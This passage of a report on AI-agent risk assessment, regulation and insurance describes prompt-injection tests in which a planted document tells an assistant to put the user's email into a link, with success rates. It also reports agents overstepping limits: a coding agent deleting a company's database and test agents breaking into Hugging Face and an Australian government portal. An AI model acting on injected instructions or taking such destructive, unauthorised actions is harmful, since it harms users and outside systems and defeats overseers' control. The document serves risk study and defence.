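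The researchers first define a scenario, such as a document with a hidden instruction to put the user's email address into a link. They then insert the attack directly into the search results, so they don't have to write a document that the search would find. If the attack fails, they also know that the assistant received it. Finally, they check the output at three later stages and score the attack 0 for failure, 0.5 for partial success or 1 for full success.

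One study of an AI assistant tested 21 attacks in each of 22 scenarios and ran every attack five times, for 2,310 runs in total. At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. When the attack came from a retrieved document, the average attack score fell from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report, so the later stages removed some of the planted material. When the user made the harmful request directly, the score rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. A company can use such results to decide where to put a defence. For this assistant, checking users' requests at the start would help more than adding another round of editing.

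The researchers then told the assistant not to include unrelated links or text. This roughly halved the average score in the scenarios they retested, but at least one attack still succeeded completely in each.

A language model judged most of the attacks. To check it, the researchers had people label 99 final reports. The model gave exactly the same score as the people in 76.8% of cases and differed by more than half a point in about 2%. Exact agreement was easier to reach because many attacks failed. The people's average score was 0.30, so between 40% and 70% of their labels must have been 0, and a judge that always answered 0 would have agreed with them that often. The developers of the other methods don't report any measurement of agreement. The researchers also published more than 10,000 records of the assistant's runs, so others can repeat the scoring.

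The scores measure what happens after an attack reaches the assistant, so they don't give the probability of harm in ordinary use. The assistant follows a fixed sequence of steps and can only search and write, so the test provides little evidence about agents that can delete data or make payments. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they studied attacks rather than accidents.

A company also has to decide how bad a measured result is. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* gives an example based on published tests of an old version of GPT-4. The model revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when asked directly, in 51% after seeing one example of such a leak, and in 84% after three. Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, grades the worst result, so the model gets the lowest grade, which applies to rates of 60% or more. Averaging the three rates would have given 45% and hidden how much the result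 depended on the examples. Eticas calls the thresholds a first attempt, so the grade is less certain than the percentages.

### Hazard analysis

Scores and attack tests usually start with a flaw or an attacker. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the American engineer Nancy Leveson developed for complex systems such as aircraft, starts with the losses that people want to prevent. The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Next, they ask how each command could be unsafe. For OWASP's water treatment agent, they might analyse the command to shut off the supply like this:

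| How the command could be unsafe | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it when it should | Contaminated water reaches homes |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | Hospitals and fire crews lose water |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | A valve closes while the pumps are running, and a pipe bursts |
| The shutdown ends too soon or lasts too long | The supply resumes before the contamination has cleared |

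Finally, the analysts look for what could cause each of these. An unnecessary shutdown could result from malware, as in OWASP's example, but also from a dirty sensor, a correct reading that the model misinterprets, or an instruction to keep the water safe "at all costs". In the last two cases, every part of the system works as designed. The analysts then write a requirement that covers several of the causes, for example that the valve closes only if two sensors on separate networks detect contamination.

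STPA doesn't show which of these problems is most likely. It also takes a lot of work, because a plant with 30 commands has 120 combinations to consider. For an agent that can write and run any program, the list of commands is endless, so the company would have to restrict the agent before it could finish the analysis. Two teams would probably draw different diagrams and find different problems. This is less damaging than a disagreement about a score, because the company can combine the two lists.

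Probabilistic risk assessment adds the missing numbers. Engineers have long used it for nuclear power stations, where they break an accident into a chain of events and estimate the chance of each. Suppose the waterworks gets two false contamination readings a year. The agent responds to 20% of them by shutting off the supply, the operator fails to reverse this in time in 10% of those cases, and the reservoir then runs dry in 25%. The expected rate is:

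2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.01 a year

That is one city-wide loss of water per century. Every assumption in the calculation is visible, so another assessor can challenge the operator's 10% without rejecting the rest.

These estimates are much less certain for AI agents than for ordinary machines. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of many similar pumps, but an agent's error rate may change whenever its developer updates the model. Suppose the waterworks can only narrow the number of false readings to between one and four a year, and the three percentages to 5–50%, 5–30% and 10–50%. The city would then lose its water once in 4,000 years if every estimate is at its lowest, and about once in three years if every estimate is at its highest. Both extremes are unlikely, but reporting only the single figure of once a century would suggest too much certainty.

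The events may also have a common cause. If malware shows the agent and the operator the same false data, the operator will probably let the shutdown continue. If the operator is certain not to act, the rate rises to one loss of water every ten years. Assessors therefore have to check at each step whether an earlier event has changed the odds.

### Which harms each method covers

| Method | Accidents without an attacker | Loss of the agent or its supplier | Injuries |
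|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Top 10 | Partly, for example as tool misuse | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| MITRE ATLAS | No | Only through attacks | Only through attacks |
| OWASP's score | Partly | Only if a flaw causes it | Yes, but on the same scale as other harm |
| AURA | Yes | Only if the assessor adds it | Only if the assessor adds it |
| ARC | Yes | No | Indirectly, through irreversible actions |
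| Probing by Ghosh and colleagues | No | Only through attacks | No |
| STPA and probabilistic risk assessment | Yes | Yes, if the company counts it as a loss | Yes |

OWASP's score only partly covers accidents, because its threat multiplier has no setting for harm that occurs without an exploit, such as an agent deleting a live database by mistake. An assessor who chose "no known exploit" for such an accident would halve the uplift. Eight of OWASP's ten scored examples begin with an attack on the system.

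Continuity is the most neglected of the three. A company could complete the Top 10, ATLAS and ARC without asking what it would do if it lost access to its model, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

### Are rough scores good enough?

Critics of numerical scores object that a figure such as 9.2 looks like a measurement but only combines opinions. OWASP partly agrees, and tells users not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. But its formula has the same weakness, because it adds up ten ratings as if the step from "none" to "partial" always equaled the step from "partial" to "full", and as if all ten traits mattered equally.

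Defenders can reply that a security team mainly needs to know what to fix first, and rough numbers are enough for that. This is true when the risks differ greatly in size. The furniture maker's estimated yearly cost from deleted storage was about twelve times that from badly worded replies, so deletion would still come first if both estimates were wrong by a factor of three.

Scores are less useful for ranking risks when many of them are similar. OWASP rates seven of its ten examples as critical, so a team that follows its advice to ignore the decimals can't rank those seven. Different methods can also rank the same risk differently. OWASP puts tool misuse first and scores it 9.9 in its example, whereas Ghosh and colleagues put it in the lowest of their three impact groups. Ghosh and colleagues classify risks for a different purpose, but a company that used both methods would still have to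 decide which to follow.

Rough numbers are also not enough when a threshold triggers a decision. AURA's agent needs a person's approval at 60 but not at 58, and either score could result from a reasonable choice of weights. A company can check for this with little effort by having two people score the agent separately. The difference matters only if the scores lead to different decisions, in which case the company should discuss the ratings that differ rather than just average the scores.

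OWASP is also developing decision trees, in which the assessor answers a series of questions to arrive at an action, such as fixing a flaw immediately. Decision trees avoid the false precision of decimal scores, but two assessors can still answer the questions differently.

To find out whether any of these scores predicts harm, researchers would have to score many agents in advance and then record what happened. The scores may miss something important, because harm in the ROGUE-AI experiments depended mostly on details of the agent's situation, whereas OWASP and ARC mostly score general traits.

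### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST is preparing guidance, in the form of control overlays, on which safeguards companies should use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of cybersecurity controls adapted from a general baseline. The controls come from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures. An overlay for agents might specify how a general rule about access applies to an agent's credentials.

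NIST plans control overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI in January 2026. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to release drafts of the first two of five volumes by the end of June, cover agents in the last volume, and finish the series in 2027. But the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only those two documents when NIST updated it on 20 October. The update renamed the project because an executive order in September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

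The overlays will focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a company may still need a separate hazard analysis for an agent that controls machines. NIST is also working on a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, and scheduled a second workshop on it for January 2026. A company could use both projects to choose safeguards, but neither is designed to produce a risk score, so the company would still have to estimate how much risk remains with those safeguards in place.

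## What do regulators and insurers require?

NIST's overlays will be voluntary for private companies, as is most of what governments have published specifically about AI agents. The binding rules come mainly from broader laws on AI models, software, personal data and banking. Depending on the law, a company may have to assess an AI system before using it, secure it, report incidents, keep services running and pay for damage. A company can't be fined just for ignoring guidance, but a court may use the guidance to judge whether the company was careful.

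### Assessing the system before use

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest binding law. It distinguishes providers, which put an AI system or model on the market under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. A retailer that buys an AI customer service agent, for example, is a deployer.

The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their purpose, such as sorting job applicants, and others because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Providers must manage the risks and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards weren't ready. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them:

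| Who has to comply | From |
|---|---|
| Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of general-purpose models sold before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Providers and deployers of systems that are high-risk because of their purpose | 2 December 2027 |
| Providers and deployers of systems that are high-risk as part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
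| Makers of machinery with high-risk AI, under separate machinery rules | 2 August 2028 |

The second row is based on Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. High-risk systems already on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit by then, it can keep selling identical units. Agents may lose this exemption sooner than most products, because their developers often replace the model and add tools. The amendment doesn't settle whether replacing the model counts as a significant change.

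The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which determines whether many systems in machines and infrastructure are high-risk. The system's intended purpose, as determined by the provider, must be to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A system meant only for convenience or efficiency doesn't count. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger people. The furniture maker's agent could fail the first test but meet the second, because it adjusts ventilation to save labour but could expose workers to fumes.

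The Act would not normally classify the retailer's refund agent, or a coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database, as high-risk. It classifies systems mostly by purpose, but the damage an agent can do depends largely on its permissions. A company can therefore give an agent permission to delete all the company's data without triggering the Act's high-risk assessment.

*Article 55* of the Act sets separate duties for developers of the most capable underlying models, which it calls general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test these models against attacks and assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and offensive hacking among those risks.

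Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own", including for American companies. The unit that uses these powers had 36 people when they took effect, The Next Web reported. Many providers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also signed a voluntary code of practice, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

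Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. According to Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks*, it advises companies to choose suitable uses, limit an agent's tools, name the people responsible, test the agent before release and require human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. The Australian state of New South Wales published checklists for its public sector in October 2025. Both are based on what an agent can do, which fits the evidence on harm better than the EU's categories do, but neither is binding.

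In China, a company that offers an agent to outsiders must generally register its algorithm and its generative AI service with regulators, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Violations can bring fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) and orders to shut down the service, which are the more serious threat for a large company.

The United States has no general federal law that requires a company to assess an agent before using it. The guidance that NIST and two security agencies published in October is voluntary. The government can still intervene through other laws. In June, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

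### Securing the system

Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to withstand both accidents and attacks once the postponed requirements take effect. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, including those that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by outsiders to exploit a system's weaknesses, including with inputs designed to make a model err, though it doesn't mention prompt injection by name.

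The EU AI Act's requirement that a system be "as resilient as possible" against errors is broad enough to include an agent that deletes the wrong database. Compliance is hard to measure, though, because a provider can't tell from this wording whether one wrong deletion in 1,000 is acceptable. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions, including those for general-purpose models.

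Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure, to protect the models from theft and sabotage. The separate duty to reduce systemic risks covers harm that the models could cause to outsiders.

The most important EU law on data leaks is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since May 2018 has required anyone who handles personal data to secure it appropriately, whatever software they use. The retailer is therefore already responsible if its agent gives one customer's address to another. The UK has kept its own version of the law. According to Freshfields, the UK's data protection regulator stressed in January 2026 that organisations remain fully responsible when they use agents.

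The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will add security requirements for manufacturers of hardware and software. Most of these requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day (2026). The Act covers products such as coding agents that people install on their computers, but it generally doesn't cover a service that runs only on the supplier's servers unless the service is part of a covered product.

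In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a long-standing ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and its current inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI relies on that power. If a company advertises an agent as secure when it isn't, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive. But the ban does not list specific safeguards, so companies learn what it requires mostly from cases against other companies.

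On 22 March 2026, China's national computer emergency centre and an industry association published guidelines on OpenClaw, an AI agent that many owners had left open to the internet. According to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026), the guidelines advise individuals to run it on a separate device or in an isolated environment, without administrator rights or sensitive personal data. They also advise cloud companies to assess and strengthen the servers they rent out.

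Draft guidelines from a Chinese standards committee later that month extended the advice to similar agents. They recommend manual approval of high-risk actions, limits on resource use and a register of every approved agent. They also advise companies to scan their networks for "shadow agents", which employees have installed without permission. These documents are guidance, but China's cybersecurity and data laws require companies to control access, encrypt data and train staff.

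Freshfields calls the non-binding advice from various governments an "initial sticking plaster response". That fairly describes its legal force, but if companies followed the advice on isolation and permissions, they would prevent many of the failures researchers have documented.

### Reporting incidents

A single incident can start several clocks, each with a different regulator:

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Time limit | Since |
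|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Deaths and other serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread violation or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Flaws that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 | 11 September 2026 |
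| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data | Breaches likely to put people at risk | 72 hours | May 2018 |
| Chinese cybersecurity rules | Companies | Security incidents | 4 hours, less for critical infrastructure | Already in force |

The limits in the first row come from the European Commission's *Article 73*. The duty to report serious incidents applies from August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk start later. The law firm Latham & Watkins says serious incidents include serious harm to property or the environment as well as to people.

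The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page also lists the deadlines for final reports, which are due within 14 days of a fix for a flaw that attackers are using and within a month for a severe incident. Products already on the market are included. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that the reporting period starts with a customer complaint or a news story just as it would with an internal discovery. A developer therefore needs someone to read such complaints and recognise the reportable ones.

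This duty covers little of what agents do wrong by themselves. According to TechTarget, it excludes routine bugs and flaws that the manufacturer fixes before anyone exploits them. Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used EchoLeak against customers, so a manufacturer would probably not have to report a similar flaw today as an exploited one. If a coding agent made private screenshots public, that might count as a severe incident because it compromises sensitive data, but the manufacturer could argue that the product's security worked normally.

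The GDPR is better suited to accidents because its definition of a breach includes accidental loss and destruction as well as disclosure. If the retailer's agent deletes 50,000 customer records and nobody can restore them, the retailer may have to report the loss within 72 hours, even though there was no intruder.

### Does the EU's law cover tests that go wrong?

The summer's break-ins by AI agents are the first major test of these rules. Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). The requests covered, among other topics, whether the companies run models in environments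 the models can't break out of.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies. It also asked whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

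The companies' best defence is Article 2(8) of the Act. Under this article, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market (quoted by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models). The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason.

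However, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources also said the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation. Anthropic's tests reached the real internet by accident, which weakens the argument that they lose the exemption on this ground.

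The timing and purpose of each run may matter more. The exemption covers work on a model before its release, so it wouldn't obviously protect a test of a model already on sale. Apollo Research argues that the Act can also apply once a company starts using a system internally. On that view, the Act would cover an unreleased agent that does ordinary work for its developer's staff but might not cover the same agent in a hacking test, even if the agent entered an outside company's server and did the same damage in both cases.

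No court has decided whether the exemption applies. If it does, the EU's strictest rules for AI developers don't cover the period when models are least tested and often run with fewer safeguards. If it doesn't, developers may have to report many minor test failures, and could respond by testing less. A rule limited to tests that affect outside systems would avoid most of that problem.

### Who has to tell the victim?

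OpenAI wrote to Services Australia about the Medicare portal breach at least 29 days after its own security team had documented it. If a 72-hour reporting rule had applied, the agency could have closed the flaw almost four weeks sooner.

The reporting duties in the table wouldn't clearly have required that message. They mostly require the victim, or the maker of a faulty product, to inform a regulator. Services Australia was the victim but couldn't report a breach it didn't know about, and OpenAI knew about the breach but didn't run the portal.

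Australia's prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", and Information Age reported in November that the government was planning tougher rules for AI. A short rule requiring companies to warn the owner of any system their agent enters without permission would fill this gap, whether the agent was in a test or in ordinary use.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal wouldn't qualify under that category.

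### Keeping services running

The EU's strongest continuity rules apply to finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. These firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, test their continuity plans and report major incidents. For any supplier that supports a critical or important function, they must also have a plan for leaving it without interrupting the service.

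Suppose a bank uses an agent to check payments for fraud, and its model provider has to withdraw the model overnight, as Anthropic did in June. If the checks are a critical function, DORA requires the bank to already have a plan for continuing them, for example with another provider or its own staff. The bank must also consider the risk of relying too heavily on one supplier, including when several of its suppliers depend on the same company.

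Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), authorities can directly supervise the most important technology suppliers to financial firms. A model provider doesn't come under that supervision just because a few banks use it. DORA also can't stop a foreign government from ordering a provider to withdraw its model.

Most other companies have fewer continuity duties. The retailer, for example, can decide whether to have a second model. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make high-risk systems robust, but doesn't require a particular one. China requires companies to prepare and rehearse emergency plans for security incidents, according to Reed Smith, but a supplier's commercial decision to retire a model would not normally count as one. Singapore's voluntary framework recommends that companies preserve their employees' core skills, which would help in any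 kind of interruption.

### Who pays for the damage?

If an agent harms a customer or a stranger, several companies may be involved: the model's developer, the supplier of the agent, and the business that used it. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, describe four grounds on which American courts might make one of them pay:

| Ground | When it applies | Example with an agent |
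|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody failed to take reasonable care | The retailer lets the warehouse arm move without a safety beam |
| Product liability | A product was defective | The arm's controller ignores its speed limit |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | An unusual activity stays very risky despite reasonable care | A court might apply this to some uses of AI |
| Employer's liability | An employee caused harm at work | A court might treat the agent like an employee |

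The fourth ground would make the biggest difference. An employer is liable for harm caused by an employee's careless act at work, even if the employer was careful. If courts extended that rule to AI agents, a victim wouldn't have to show which company made a mistake. Weil and colleagues consider this extension plausible, but it isn't established law.

These grounds work best for physical injuries. A rental firm that loses only bookings and income would often have to rely on its contract with the software supplier, which may cap the supplier's liability at a small sum. Reed Smith finds that existing rules in China also don't clearly settle who is liable when an agent goes wrong, and recommends using contracts to set out who will cover which losses.

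The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive also covers the loss of personal files, but not of data used for work. A company like PocketOS therefore could not use the directive to recover the cost of a deleted business database.

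### Which insurance policies might pay?

Most business insurance policies predate AI agents and were usually written with intruders, broken machines or careless employees in mind. The table shows which policies might cover some typical losses. Wordings differ, so one insurer may cover an event that another does not.

| Loss | Policy that might pay | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the company's own database | Cyber insurance | Whether it covers system failures and mistakes, or only break-ins |
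| The agent deletes a client's data | Professional liability | Whether the policy excludes AI |
| The warehouse arm injures a visiting driver | General liability | Whether the policy excludes generative AI |
| The model provider has an outage | Cyber insurance with cover for suppliers' failures | Whether the outage lasted longer than the waiting period |
| A government orders the model's withdrawal | Possibly none | Nothing broke, and policies often exclude government action |

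The insurance in the first row may not cover an agent's own mistake. Many cyber policies pay for lost data and income after a "security failure", such as unauthorised access. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a valid token, so an insurer could argue that no security failure occurred. Some policies also cover "system failure", which can include accidental deletion. A company that uses agents should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that "system failure" includes actions an AI system chose itself.

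Insurers have also begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, that arise from generative AI. A narrower one excludes only those other harms. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an exclusion for some professional and management policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

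These exclusions are optional, so their existence doesn't show how many policies contain them. They could still greatly affect cover for physical harm. If an agent built on a language model moves the warehouse arm into a visiting driver, the broad exclusion could remove cover that the retailer would have had with a conventionally programmed arm. The insurer and the retailer might then argue over whether the injury arose from the model or a missing safety beam.

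### Why the risk is hard to price

Insurers usually start with past claims when setting a price, but there are few claims for AI agents. Suppose an insurer covers 500 companies for a year, and three of them lose $150,000 each because an agent deleted the wrong data. The average cost is $900 per company. But three losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 losses a year, so the right price before expenses could be as low as $190 or as high as $2,600 per company. A new model could also make the claims data out of date before the insurer has collected enough.

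Public incident lists don't solve this, because they lack the number of agents in use and usually the cost of the damage too.

Losses may also occur together. Weil and colleagues warn that one model's failure could affect many applications at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $150,000 loss. If the losses are independent, it expects to pay $1.5 million a year and would very rarely pay more than $3 million. If they all come from one fault that occurs on average once a century, the average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer owes $150 million in the year the fault occurs. An insurer that can't rule this out has to hold much more money in reserve, limit what it will pay, or exclude the risk.

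Weil and colleagues, some of whom work for a Japanese insurance group, recommend new actuarial methods, compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, and liability without proof of carelessness for certain harms. Compulsory insurance would give victims someone to claim from and give insurers more data. It could also keep small companies out of the market if insurers set prices high because they don't yet know the risk.

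An insurer can price some safeguards without a good estimate of how often agents fail. In the furniture maker's assessment, a seven-day delay on deletions cut the expected cost of each wrong deletion by about 92%. If the insurer accepts that figure, the delay justifies the same percentage discount on the part of the premium that covers wrong deletions, whatever the failure rate. The insurer would still have to check that the agent can't switch off the delay.
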